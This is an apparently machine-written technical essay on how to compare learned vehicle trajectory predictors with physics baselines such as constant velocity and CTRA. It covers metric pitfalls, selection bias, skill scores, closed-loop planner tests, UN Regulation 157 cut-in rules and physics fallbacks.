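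Freeway studies can also report different errors for baselines with the same name. In *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues compared two earlier papers that both used a "constant velocity" Kalman filter. The root mean squared error after one second was 0.73 metres in one paper and 0.48 in the other, so a network with an error of 0.6 metres would have beaten only the first baseline. Neither paper gave enough detail to reproduce its filter. They also used different selections of NGSIM data and different sampling rates, which may explain part of the gap.

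Mercat and colleagues therefore published their code and fitted the filter with an optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks. The filter reads three seconds of past positions and predicts the next five seconds. The optimiser adjusts the process noise, measurement noise and initial values to make the recorded positions in the training data as probable as possible under the filter's predictions. The fitted filter had a mean error of 0.46 metres after one second and 4.99 metres after five. Its root mean squared errors were almost the same as those in the first paper, so fitting did not make the predicted positions more accurate. It did produce realistic uncertainty estimates, since the average predicted ellipse closely matched the actual spread of the errors.

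Kim and Kong used fixed noise values in the filter used for their five physics paths, including 1 metre for position and 1.5 m/s for speed. Fitting these values to the hand-labelled nuScenes tracks might have reduced the 1.18-metre error of their constant-velocity path.

A physics baseline also needs rules for stopping and stationary cars. Kim and Kong clip the speed at zero so that a braking car doesn't reverse after it stops. Clipping doesn't help if a stationary car has a small positive acceleration reading, so the baseline should also set acceleration to zero at standstill. The handling of stationary cars can change which physics model looks best. In the Chalmers test, CTRA missed the true position by more than a metre at 3.5 seconds in 57.2 percent of samples, compared with 55.9 percent for CTRV, although CTRA's mean error was smaller. If CTRA had done as well as CTRV on stationary cars,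 its miss rate would have been about 55.5 percent.

Researchers should choose the best physics model on validation data, because choosing it on the test data would give the baseline information that the network doesn't have. The chosen model can still do worse than another on the test set. For turns at one position per second, CA was slightly better than CV on Gadzhiev and Morochko's 648 validation cases, with errors of 8.72 and 8.93 metres, so they used CA as the baseline. On the test set, CA's error was 9.13 metres and CV's was 8.50. The network's advantage was 26.6 percent over CA but would have been 21.1 percent over CV. Publishing the results of all the physics models lets readers see when this happens.

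### The same measurements and vehicles

Networks often receive more than positions. *UniTraj*, a framework that converts several driving datasets to one format, supplies networks with each vehicle's velocity, heading and acceleration (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024). If a constant-velocity baseline for the same vehicles calculates its velocity from two noisy positions, part of the network's advantage may come from a better speed estimate, so the physics model should start from the same velocity the network receives.

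Even if both predictors start from the same state, that state can be unrealistically accurate if a tracker estimated it after the drive using later frames. A comparison meant to apply to a moving car should give both predictors only the estimates available at the moment of prediction.

A network may also use a map or neighbouring vehicles, since it is designed to learn from them. But the study should list these inputs, because they determine what the comparison can show. In Kim and Kong's experiment, Trajectron++ received a map and the planned path of the recording car, so its advantage over CV reflects both this extra information and what it learned from past motion.

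A fair comparison also tests both predictors on the same vehicles. Kim and Kong tested only vehicles with a full history of eight positions, because their filter needed time to estimate speed and turn rate. This treats both predictors equally, but the result doesn't apply to a vehicle that has just come into view.

### One path against six

A network that predicts six paths and is scored on the closest one has an advantage over a physics model that predicts only one. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) still makes this comparison. It scores constant velocity (CV) and other single-path predictors on their only path, and several networks on the best of six. It also selects the path with the lowest average error separately from the path with the lowest final error, so the two errors reported for a network can come from different paths.

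The nuScenes results in *CoverNet* show how much this matters. The table gives average errors in metres over six seconds for CV and three of the networks. The one-path column uses each network's most probable path.

| Predictor | One path | Best of 5 | Best of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 4.61 | – | – |
| MultiPath, 64 paths | 5.05 | 2.32 | 1.86 |
| CoverNet, 2,206 fixed paths | 5.41 | 2.62 | 1.63 |
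| CoverNet, 774 paths, partly adapted to the vehicle's speed | 3.87 | 1.96 | 1.28 |

CoverNet with 2,206 fixed paths was 17 percent worse than CV on its most probable path and 43 percent better on the best of five. Seven of the 15 network versions in the study had a larger error than CV when scored on a single path, even though all of them received the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turn rate.

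Scoring only a network's most probable path gives it one guess, the same as the baseline, but can put it at a disadvantage if it was trained to produce a varied set of paths. Messaoud, Deo and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention*, trained versions of one network with different numbers of paths. On nuScenes, the single-path version had an average error of 3.48 metres, while the most probable path from two 16-path versions had errors of 3.77 and 3.69 metres. The single-path version gives the fairest comparison with the constant-velocity (CV) baseline, and its error was 25 percent lower than CV's. Scoring the best of 16 paths, which had an error of 1.02 metres, would have made the advantage look like 78 percent.

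The alternative is to let the physics model also predict several paths. Mercat and colleagues multiplied the estimated speed by six factors, chosen to represent a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent. They do not list the factors, but such a curve gives speeds from about 19 percent below to 19 percent above the estimate. All six paths keep the same heading, because varying it did not improve results on the freeway. The table compares this model with ordinary CV at five seconds.

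| Score at 5 s | CV, one path | CV, six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Final error, most probable path | 4.99 m | 5.14 m |
| Final error, closest path | 4.99 m | 2.28 m |
| Miss rate at 2 m | 71% | 30% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 4.44 | 5.39 |

The closest-path error fell by 54 percent without any new information about the driver. The six-path model also missed less often than a network with six predefined manoeuvres, which missed in 44 percent of cases. But its negative log-likelihood got worse, which means it assigned less probability to the places where vehicles ended up. A best-of-six score can therefore improve while the predicted probabilities become less accurate. Mercat and colleagues think a better estimate of the uncertainty around each path could improve the negative log-likelihood. For city traffic, a similar baseline could start from CTRA and vary the acceleration and turn rate, with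 the amount of variation fitted to the training data.

### The nuScenes physics oracle

Many papers that use nuScenes include the physics oracle from *CoverNet*, which keeps whichever of the CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA paths has the lowest average error. If eᵢ(m) is the average error of model m for vehicle i, and there are N vehicles, then

oracle error = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ eᵢ(m)

error of the best single model = minₘ (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(m).

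The oracle chooses the more accurate model for each vehicle, so its error can never be larger than that of the best single model. Suppose one car cruises and another brakes. CV is off by 0.2 metres for the cruising car and 4 metres for the braking car, while CA is off by 3 metres and 0.5 metres. The mean error is 2.1 metres for CV, 1.75 metres for CA and 0.35 metres for the oracle.

The published scores below are average and final errors over six seconds. The second dataset is a private collection of 60 hours of driving in Singapore. The networks' average errors are for the most probable path.

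| Predictor | nuScenes: ADE, FDE | Singapore: ADE, FDE |
|---|---|---|
| CV | 4.61 m, 11.21 m | 3.63 m, 9.86 m |
| Physics oracle | 3.70 m, 9.09 m | 1.88 m, 5.72 m |
| Network with a single path (MTP) | 4.17 m, 9.37 m | 1.88 m, 5.22 m |
| CoverNet, partly adapted paths | 3.87 m, 9.26 m | 2.18 m, 5.84 m |

In *CoverNet*, no network matched the oracle on nuScenes when predicting a single path. Messaoud and colleagues report an average error of 3.69 metres and a final error of 9.06 metres for the oracle. Their best network had the same average error and a lower final error of 8.57 metres.

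No car could achieve the oracle's score without knowing the future, and part of the oracle's advantage is luck. Suppose four equally good models had independent sideways errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each would be off by 0.80 metres on average, but the closest of the four would be off by only 0.26 metres on average. The real physics models share some of their errors, so the effect is smaller for them, but not zero. *CoverNet* gives no separate scores for CA, CTRV and CTRA, so we can't tell how much of the 0.91-metre difference between CV and the oracle comes from better motion models and how much from hindsight.

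Kim and Kong's results on a three-second horizon separate these effects better. Choosing the best of their five physics paths in hindsight gave an average error of 0.74 metres, 18 percent below the 0.90 metres of Trajectron++. The best single physics path, constant velocity (CV), had an error 30 percent above that of Trajectron++. Kim and Kong also averaged the five paths, weighting each by how well it matched the vehicle's recent motion. A car could do this while driving, but the average did not outperform Trajectron++.

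The oracle still shows the best result that selecting among these four models could achieve, so a network that beats it with a single predicted path has passed a demanding test. Papers should report the oracle's score next to those of the four separate models and label it as a hindsight score.

### How target selection affects the result

In most traffic, the next few seconds are easy to predict, so researchers often look for harder cases. One way is to run a Kalman filter and keep the vehicles it predicts badly. Feng and colleagues define "Kalman difficulty" as the final displacement error of a linear Kalman filter. With a six-second horizon, the difficulty was below 10 metres in about 24 percent of Waymo cases, 42 percent of nuScenes cases and 46 percent of Argoverse 2 cases. They argue that the many simple scenes add noise to an evaluation and that the rare, complex ones matter more for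 safety.

Keeping only the test cases that a filter predicted badly is reasonable for comparing one network with another. It biases the comparison against a physics model similar to the filter, because it keeps the cases in which that model failed. Suppose a constant-velocity (CV) model and a network are each off by 1 metre in half of all cases and 9 metres in the other half, independently of each other, so both have a mean error of 5 metres. If a researcher keeps only the cases in which CV was off by 9 metres, CV's mean error rises to 9 metres and the network's stays at 5. The network then appears 44 percent better, although the two are equally accurate across all cases.

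Feng and colleagues keep the easy cases and report results by difficulty, which they measure as the filter's final error. On nuScenes, the MTR network, trained on several datasets, scored 2.23 where the filter's error was below 30 metres and 4.20 where it was between 50 and 100. The score is the final error of the best of six paths plus a penalty of at most 1 for giving that path a low probability. In the hardest group, MTR's final error must therefore have been at least about 92 percent lower than the filter's, but this is weak evidence of how the filter performs in ordinary traffic. The paper gives results by difficulty for two versions of MTR but not for any physics model, whose scores would have been most informative for the easiest cases.

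Other kinds of selection can have a similar effect. *CoverNet* removed vehicles that stayed still for the whole prediction period, and CV predicts those vehicles almost perfectly. On Waymo, MotionCNN was more accurate than CV for the vehicles selected for the prediction challenge but less accurate for the others.

A test set can include extra difficult cases if the study also reports results for all vehicles, or weights each group by how common it is in traffic. Selecting cases by their current speed or turn rate is safer than selecting them by a predictor's error, and also creates groups that a car could detect while driving.

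### The skill score

The skill score expresses the difference between two predictors as a share of the baseline's error. At horizon h it is

S(h) = 1 − E_network(h) / E_physics(h),

where E is the mean displacement error. A perfect network scores 100 percent, one that only equals the physics model scores zero, and a worse one has a negative score. Gadzhiev and Morochko use the same formula under the name "advantage", but apply it to the average over six seconds.

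The Chalmers network's skill score against CTRA at 0.44 seconds is 1 − 0.029/0.020, or −45 percent. The table shows its skill against each physics model.

| Horizon | Against CV | Against CA | Against CTRV | Against CTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 s | +31% | +17% | −4% | −45% |
| 0.88 s | +62% | +54% | +44% | +24% |
| 1.75 s | +68% | +62% | +55% | +43% |
| 3.50 s | +59% | +56% | +48% | +42% |
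| Average error over all eight horizons | +63% | +58% | +50% | +42% |

The last row has no negative values, so a paper that reported only the average error would show no sign of CTRA's early lead. The skill score for the average error is a mean of the scores at each horizon, weighted by that horizon's share of the physics model's total error. CTRA's errors at the eight horizons total 5.13 metres. The error at 0.44 seconds contributes 0.4 percent of this, and the last three horizons contribute 76 percent.

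Even a serious fault at the first horizon would have little effect on the average error. If the network's error at 0.44 seconds were ten times larger, 29 centimetres instead of 2.9, its skill at that horizon would be −1,350 percent, but its skill on the average error would fall only from 42 to 37 percent, and its final error would not change. The procedure therefore includes horizons of 0.5 and 1 second. Datasets with two positions per second, such as nuScenes, already include positions at both horizons.

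A comparison should give the errors in metres alongside the skill scores, because a trivial difference produces a large percentage when the baseline's error is very small. If CV predicts a parked car exactly, the baseline's error is zero and the score is undefined. The −45 percent above corresponds to a difference of 9 millimetres. The published errors are rounded to the nearest millimetre, so the true score could be from about −39 to −51 percent.

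### Manoeuvres, large errors and confidence intervals

Researchers should report errors for each manoeuvre at each horizon. The Chalmers thesis gives errors by manoeuvre only for the average over all horizons and for the last one, 3.5 seconds, so readers can't tell whether CTRA's early lead comes from turns, straights or both. Researchers should also check that each path is in the right manoeuvre group. Gadzhiev and Morochko first took a vehicle's final direction from the last half metre of its path. Measurement errors made some stopped vehicles appear to drift backwards slightly, and this rule counted them as turning. The researchers replaced the rule before training, then plotted 100 paths from each of five groups and found only three of the 500 in the wrong group.

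A mean can also hide rare, large errors. Suppose one predictor is off by 1 metre for each of 100 vehicles, and another is off by 0.5 metres for 95 of them and 10.5 metres for the other five. Both have a mean error of 1 metre, but the second could predict that a car will be in the wrong lane or beyond a stop line. Reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the mean of the worst 5 percent of errors, shows the difference.

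Miss rates at several error thresholds also help compare the models. At 3.5 seconds in the Chalmers test, CTRA was off by more than half a metre in 76.1 percent of samples and the network in 61.9 percent. For errors above 2 metres, the rates were 32.4 and 12.5 percent. The network thus had 61 percent fewer errors above 2 metres than CTRA, but only 19 percent fewer above half a metre. Miss rates can't replace the percentiles because they don't show how large the misses are.

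The confidence interval should be paired, which means calculating it from the difference between the two predictors' errors on each vehicle. Hard cases tend to be hard for both predictors, and pairing removes this shared variation. Suppose each predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 3 metres over 1,000 vehicles, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.9. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in mean error is plus or minus 0.26 metres without pairing and 0.08 metres with it.

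Gadzhiev and Morochko calculated their intervals with a bootstrap. They drew test scenarios at random, with replacement, to form a new test set, and used the same draw for every model. They also drew at random from the ten trained copies of the network, to include the variation between training runs. They repeated this 10,000 times, calculating the skill score each time. At ten positions per second, the network's skill against CV was 30.0 percent for vehicles, and the middle 95 percent of the bootstrap results ran from 29.3 to 30.6. For cyclists and motorcyclists, the interval included zero at every sampling rate, so the study doesn't show which model is better for them.

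Resampling works only if the units are independent. If ten nearly identical samples come from one manoeuvre, treating them as independent makes the interval about three times too narrow. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* keeps its test drivers out of the training data, but its 2,233 test samples come from only three people. Resampling those samples would show how certain the result is for these three drivers. A claim about other drivers would require resampling whole drivers, and three are too few for a useful interval. The worst 1 percent is only 22 samples, which may come from a handful of manoeuvres. The Chalmers test has a similar problem because its samples overlap and come from a single day.

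### Is CTRA too low a bar?

CTRA has no information about lanes, traffic lights or other vehicles, so beating it at three seconds is weak evidence that a network with all three predicts well. Gadzhiev and Morochko tested a network that was about 30 percent better than CV but still had a final error of more than 8 metres.

The comparison is more useful as a minimum test, because a network that fails it usually has an identifiable fault. Comparing an early version of that same network with CV showed that it was not using velocity. Comparing it with other networks that had the same fault would not have revealed this. The Waymo challenge ranking could not show that MotionCNN predicted movement for parked cars, because the ranking excluded nearly all of those cars. Best-of-five scores also hid the fact that seven network versions in *CoverNet* had a most probable path worse than CV's.

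A negative skill score may reflect a difference of only a few millimetres, or a starting state more accurate than a moving car could measure, rather than a fault in the network. If the gap remains after correcting for these, the usual causes are missing velocity inputs, wrong time intervals, too little ordinary driving in the training data, and a training loss dominated by errors in the last seconds of the prediction.

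The constant-velocity model is also a stronger baseline on freeways than it may seem. Mercat and colleagues trained a recurrent network that used only the vehicle's own past motion and had motion equations built in. Its mean error was 13 percent below the constant-velocity model's after one second and 9 percent below after five. At five seconds, both missed by more than 2 metres in 71 percent of cases. A small network of this kind is a sensible second baseline for networks that also use a map and surrounding traffic, because the difference in error between them shows how much the extra information contributes.

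## What the comparison says about driving safety

A smaller displacement error makes driving safer only if it changes what the car does. If two predictors lead a car to brake equally hard at the same moment, the difference between their errors doesn't affect safety. Whether a smaller error affects safety depends on how far ahead the car needs to predict and how its planner uses the prediction.

### How far ahead a car must predict to brake in time

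A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and braking at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/(2b) seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would hit the obstacle. The table uses b = 8 m/s², roughly the limit on dry asphalt. The last column adds an illustrative half second for detecting the obstacle and building up brake pressure.

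| Closing speed | Stopping distance | Latest start of braking before impact | With a delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 90 km/h | 39 m | 1.6 s | 2.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 2.3 s | 2.8 s |

In the error budget for a car at 15 m/s, CTRA's combined error is about 1 metre after 1.4 seconds and 5 metres after 2.8 seconds. A standing obstacle is much easier to predict, provided the model sets its acceleration to zero. If the vehicle ahead is moving, the latest time to brake depends on the difference in speed. A car at 130 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h closes at 50 km/h, so it can also wait until 0.9 seconds before impact to brake. Emergency braking therefore often needs only the short horizon at which CTRA performs well, even on a motorway.

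Judging whether the braking will be enough takes a longer prediction, because the gap keeps shrinking until the two speeds match. From a closing speed of 50 km/h, matching speeds takes 1.7 seconds, and the vehicle ahead may brake in that time. Comfortable driving needs an even longer horizon. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², a car closing at 50 km/h must start braking 3.5 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead, and at that horizon a learned predictor is usually more accurate.

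### When emergency braking comes too late

Stellet (2016), in *Statistical modelling of algorithms for signal processing*, analysed an emergency brake that assumes constant acceleration in a straight line. It calculates how hard the car would have to brake to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead:

required braking = b_ahead + v²/(2x),

where b_ahead is how hard the vehicle ahead is braking, v is the closing speed and x is the gap. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead doesn't stop first. The brake activates when the required braking reaches a threshold, 6 m/s² in Stellet's example, which is also the rate at which the car then brakes.

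Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the vehicle ahead is braking at 2 m/s². The required braking is 2 + 100/40 = 4.5 m/s², and it reaches the 6 m/s² threshold after 0.48 seconds. If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² at that moment, it just avoids the collision. A constant-velocity (CV) version of the formula leaves out the braking of the vehicle ahead and reaches the threshold 0.33 seconds later. The car then hits the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of 24 km/h. Including acceleration can therefore prevent a collision even when it reduces the position error by only a metre or so.

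This calculation assumes perfect measurements. An error of 1 m/s² in the other vehicle's acceleration changes the required braking by the same amount, so a real system has to wait for reasonable certainty before it brakes. Stellet calculated the effect for a system that uses a stereo camera and activates only at 90 percent certainty. The calculation covered rear-end conflicts, weighted by how often different gaps and speeds occur in traffic and by how hard the leading vehicle had braked in 111 real accidents. With perfect measurements and a sensor range of 40 metres, braking removed about 95 percent of the collision energy on average. Measurement and prediction uncertainty lowered the system's effectiveness by about 20 percent. Stellet assumed the best possible state estimate, so the reduction would probably be larger with an actual tracker.

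Short delays in braking matter because the car keeps traveling at full speed until it brakes. If a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h starts braking at 8 m/s² 0.1 seconds too late to stop in time, it hits the obstacle at 17 km/h. At 130 km/h, the same delay leads to an impact at 27 km/h.

Activating earlier would avoid this but cause more false alarms, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. A system that checks for a collision ten times per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in 100,000 of those decisions were a false alarm, it would brake for no reason about once every three hours. A predictor with a small mean error can still be unusable for emergency braking if its rare large errors trigger the brake.

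### Equal errors with opposite consequences

Displacement error ignores direction, but direction often determines whether an error is dangerous. Suppose a car is driving straight and another is slightly in front, in the lane to its right. Both are 1.8 metres wide, so they can collide only if their centres are less than 1.8 metres apart sideways. The table shows four predictions of that sideways distance two seconds ahead, each off by 1.5 metres.

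| True distance | Predicted distance | What the car does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m, cutting in | 0 m | Brakes | Correct reaction |
| 1.5 m, cutting in | 3.0 m | Keeps its speed | Missed cut-in, possible collision |
| 3.0 m, staying in lane | 1.5 m | Brakes | False alarm |
| 3.0 m, staying in lane | 4.5 m | Keeps its speed | None |

The final displacement error is 1.5 metres in every row, so all four would count as hits under a miss rate with a 2-metre limit. A 5-metre error in the position of a car driving away on another road would count as a miss, although it has no effect on safety.

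The consequences of an error along the road also depend on its direction. If the vehicle ahead starts to brake, CV predicts it too far forward, so the following car reacts too late. CTRA makes the same error until the tracker has measured the braking, and then tends to predict the vehicle too close. If the driver ahead only taps the brake, CTRA extends a deceleration of 2 m/s² over the whole horizon and predicts the vehicle up to 9 metres too close after three seconds, which could cause a false alarm.

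A comparison of predictors can capture these differences by counting missed and false conflicts separately, in addition to measuring errors in metres. In a missed conflict, the true path comes too close to the car's own path but the predicted path does not. In a false conflict, the reverse is true. These counts do not show how the planner reacts to the predictions. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which a planner uses the predictions to drive a simulated car.

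### Physics models and networks with two planners

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The test used three transformer-based networks (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot) and a smaller version of each. MTR has 65.2 million parameters and its small version has 9.3 million. All six networks were trained on four other datasets, so nuPlan's traffic was new to them.

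One of the two physics models predicted constant velocity (CV) along the vehicle's heading. The other produced six paths by varying the turn rate (none, slightly left, slightly right) or the acceleration (none, moderate acceleration, moderate braking, strong braking). An oracle that replayed the true future served as the upper limit.

Each predictor was paired with two planners. The simpler one uses only the most probable path of each surrounding vehicle. The contingency planner makes separate plans for different predicted paths, but all the plans begin identically, so the car can delay choosing between them until it is clearer what the other driver is doing.

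Bouzidi and colleagues chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the car and another road user would arrive at nearly the same time at the point where their paths meet. They scored the driving from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and distance from danger, and gave a scene zero if the car caused a collision or left the road. The table shows the average error of the best of up to six paths during the simulation, followed by the collision rate and mean score with each planner.

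| Predictor | Error | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 0 m | 12%, 0.746 | 2%, 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12%, 0.697 | 8%, 0.818 |
| MTR, small | 0.98 m | 16%, 0.697 | 2%, 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14%, 0.654 | 6%, 0.837 |
| Wayformer, small | 0.88 m | 10%, 0.693 | 4%, 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14%, 0.585 | 8%, 0.790 |
| Autobot, small | 1.18 m | 14%, 0.580 | 4%, 0.805 |
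| Physics model | 2.93 m (CV), 1.52 m (six paths) | 18%, 0.697 | 4%, 0.748 |

With the simple planner, the physics model scored the same as the two MTR networks and higher than the other four, but it also had the highest collision rate. With the contingency planner, it scored lowest, although its collision rate was half that of the full-size MTR. The car drove more slowly and less smoothly with the physics model than with any network, and it came closer to a collision on average. Bouzidi and colleagues report only one physics result per planner and don't say which of the two models produced it.

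The planner affected the collision rate more than the predictor did. Even with perfect knowledge of the future, the simple planner caused collisions in 12 percent of the scenes. Replacing it with the contingency planner reduced collisions for every predictor, and for the physics model the rate fell from 18 to 4 percent.

With the contingency planner, driving quality declined only when the best-of-six error in a scene exceeded about 1.3 metres. The networks' average errors are below this level, and those of both physics models are above it. This could explain why the planner drove better with the small MTR than with the large one, despite the small one's slightly larger error, and why the physics model scored worst.

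Bouzidi and colleagues also suggest that the simple planner benefits from stable predictions. Unstable predictions make the planner change its plan repeatedly, which can lead to jerky driving. They measured instability as how far the predicted end point moves from one time step to the next, relative to the vehicle's speed. The value was about 1.1 for the physics models, 2.6 for MTR, and 5.5 and 6.1 for the two Autobot networks. The link between stability and driving scores depends heavily on the Autobot networks, which had both the least stable predictions and the lowest driving scores.

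MTR's 12 percent collision rate represents six collisions in 50 scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 24 percent, so the test can't rank predictors by safety. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, so a driver who would have braked to let the car in did not brake.

### Traffic that reacts, and the cost of slow predictions

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already tested CV, CA and several learned predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator in which other road users do react. The main planner, DESPOT, compares many possible futures before choosing a speed, so it needs many predictions for each decision. The score combines the car's speed, its smoothness and how rarely it came within 1 metre of another road user.

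The table shows the driving scores when the planner had to keep up with real time and when it had 10 or 30 times as long. Higher scores are better. HiVT and LaneGCN are networks that use a map and the surrounding traffic.

| Predictor | Computing time | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| CA | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
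| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |

In real time, the two physics models were clearly better than the networks, because the planner could examine more futures with them before it had to act. When the planner had 30 times as long, the gap nearly closed and the LSTM slightly overtook CV, but CA still had the highest score. Faster computers would therefore remove most of the physics models' advantage. A slow network would also be much less of a handicap for a planner that needs only one prediction per decision. The differences in the last column are small for a test with 50 scenarios per predictor.

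Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between a predictor's average displacement error on recorded data and how well the car drove. When they measured the error during the simulated drives instead, the correlation was strong. They attribute the difference to what they call the dynamics gap. A prediction changes how the car drives, other drivers respond, and the resulting traffic differs from the recording. They estimate that this gap accounts for 77 percent of the mismatch between error on recorded data and driving performance with a simple planner, and 70 percent with DESPOT.

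Unlike Bouzidi and colleagues, the other study found that stable predictions had little to do with driving performance. The two studies used different planners and each compared only about eight predictors, so neither result settles how much stability matters in general.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) used far more scenarios, 9,059 from nuScenes, but only one planner. The study correlated driving performance with prediction error separately for MTR, Autobot and Wayformer, reversing the sign of the error so that a positive correlation meant smaller errors went with better driving. The correlations were between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive better where the error was larger. The correlation between prediction error and collisions was close to zero.

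These correlations don't show that inaccurate predictions improve driving, because they compare different scenarios for the same network. A free-flowing road could produce both larger errors in metres and faster progress. The correlation with travel efficiency alone was about −0.3, which fits this explanation. To find out whether accuracy helps, the researchers would need to compare a more accurate and a less accurate predictor in the same scenario. They listed CV among their predictors but reported no correlations for it.

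Da and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to accuracy in simple scenes and to the spread of the predicted paths in critical ones. Its correlation with driving performance was positive but weak for all three networks, at 0.18 to 0.27. A CV or CTRA model that outputs a single path has no spread, so it would score poorly in every critical scene. A fair comparison would use the uncertainty ellipse from the model's tracking filter as its spread.

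### Which cut-ins a car must avoid under UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses simple kinematics to define which collisions an automated car must be able to avoid. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision when three conditions hold. The other vehicle keeps its speed along the road, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision exceeds

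v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The times in the last two conditions refer to the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term is the braking time from the start of this section, with 6 instead of 8 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds leave some time for the brakes to respond. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The car must therefore avoid the collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. At 20 m/s the limit is 2.0 seconds, so the rule mostly concerns horizons at which physics models are still fairly accurate.

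The constant speed in this rule defines the test case. It doesn't mean that vehicles cutting in keep their speed, or that the car should predict them with a CV model. If the other driver cuts in and then brakes, the formula no longer applies, but the car must still avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation also requires the car to anticipate critical situations that could become imminent, such as a vehicle cutting in.

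An annex describes two models of a competent and careful driver, which authorities can use to decide whether a collision was preventable. One model notices a cut-in once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The other model checks earlier whether the two vehicles could meet:

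sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap along the road + both vehicle lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

Both sides of the condition assume constant velocity. If the other car is 20 metres ahead, the closing speed is 10 m/s and each car is 4.5 metres long, the right-hand side is 3.0 seconds. In the five-second lane change from the section on error growth, with 2.2 metres between the sides of the cars at the start, the condition becomes true only about 1.1 seconds after the other car starts to move over. A predictor that detected the turn signal could react before then. CTRA uses neither turn signals nor surrounding traffic. For the automated car's own lane changes, the regulation lists both among the things to consider when judging whether another vehicle might move into the same lane.

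The regulation relies on distance instead of prediction to handle braking by the vehicle ahead. The car must avoid a collision even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too closely. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the following car can start braking up to 1.6 seconds after the one ahead without hitting it. A sufficient gap therefore protects against sudden braking, which neither CTRA nor a network can reliably predict.

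Newer rules rely less on such formulas. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A GlobalAutoRegs report of the forum's March session describes the drafts as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include a comparison with a physics baseline in its safety case, but would still need to show how the predictions affect the driving.

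### A physics model as a runtime check or fallback

A physics model can also run alongside a network in the car and help detect the network's faults. If the network uses the wrong time interval between positions, as in the Argoverse 2 test with sparse tracks, and calculates a speed of 150 m/s for a car travelling at 15 m/s, its predicted position one second ahead could be more than 100 metres beyond CTRA's. Even a very loose check would catch that difference.

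Smaller disagreements are harder to interpret. If a cruising driver brakes suddenly and the braking takes 0.4 seconds to build up to 8 m/s², then one second after the braking starts the car is 2.6 metres behind the position CTRA predicted. A network that recognised the brake lights might predict this correctly, but a check with a limit of 2 metres would replace its prediction with CTRA's wrong one. Having the planner consider both paths when they disagree is safer, although it leads to more unnecessary braking.

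Once a vehicle has been visible for a second or two, the system can also compare the network's and CTRA's earlier one-second predictions with the vehicle's actual position. If the network has repeatedly done much worse than CTRA, something is probably wrong with its input. This check needs only past data, but it can't warn of an error in the first prediction after a vehicle appears.

Some systems replace a physically impossible prediction with a rule-based path. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* argues that these fallback paths often perform worse than learned ones and require expert knowledge. Its network instead builds each path between the edges of the road. When the researchers altered the road layout to provoke errors, 1 percent of its predictions left the road, compared with 66 percent for the network they started from.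 A CTRA fallback would not keep predictions on the road, because CTRA has no information about the road.

A physics fallback is weakest where drivers react to each other. Suppose a car in the next lane is approaching a stopped lorry, and its driver is about to swerve into the automated car's lane. CTRA predicts that the car will drive straight into the lorry, so the fallback does not predict the cut-in until the swerve begins. When two lanes merge, the fallback can also make the automated car too cautious. CTRA predicts that a driver in the other lane will keep going, so the automated car may stop and wait even when that driver is about to make room.

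These problems are smaller if the fallback is used for only a second or so while the car slows down and increases its distance from other vehicles. It also helps if the planner allows for several paths, such as braking and slight turns to either side. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the contingency planner in 50 interactive scenes, and it had two collisions with a physics model and two with the small Wayformer. But they used the same predictor throughout each drive, so their test doesn't show how a planner would cope with a sudden switch from a network to a physics model.
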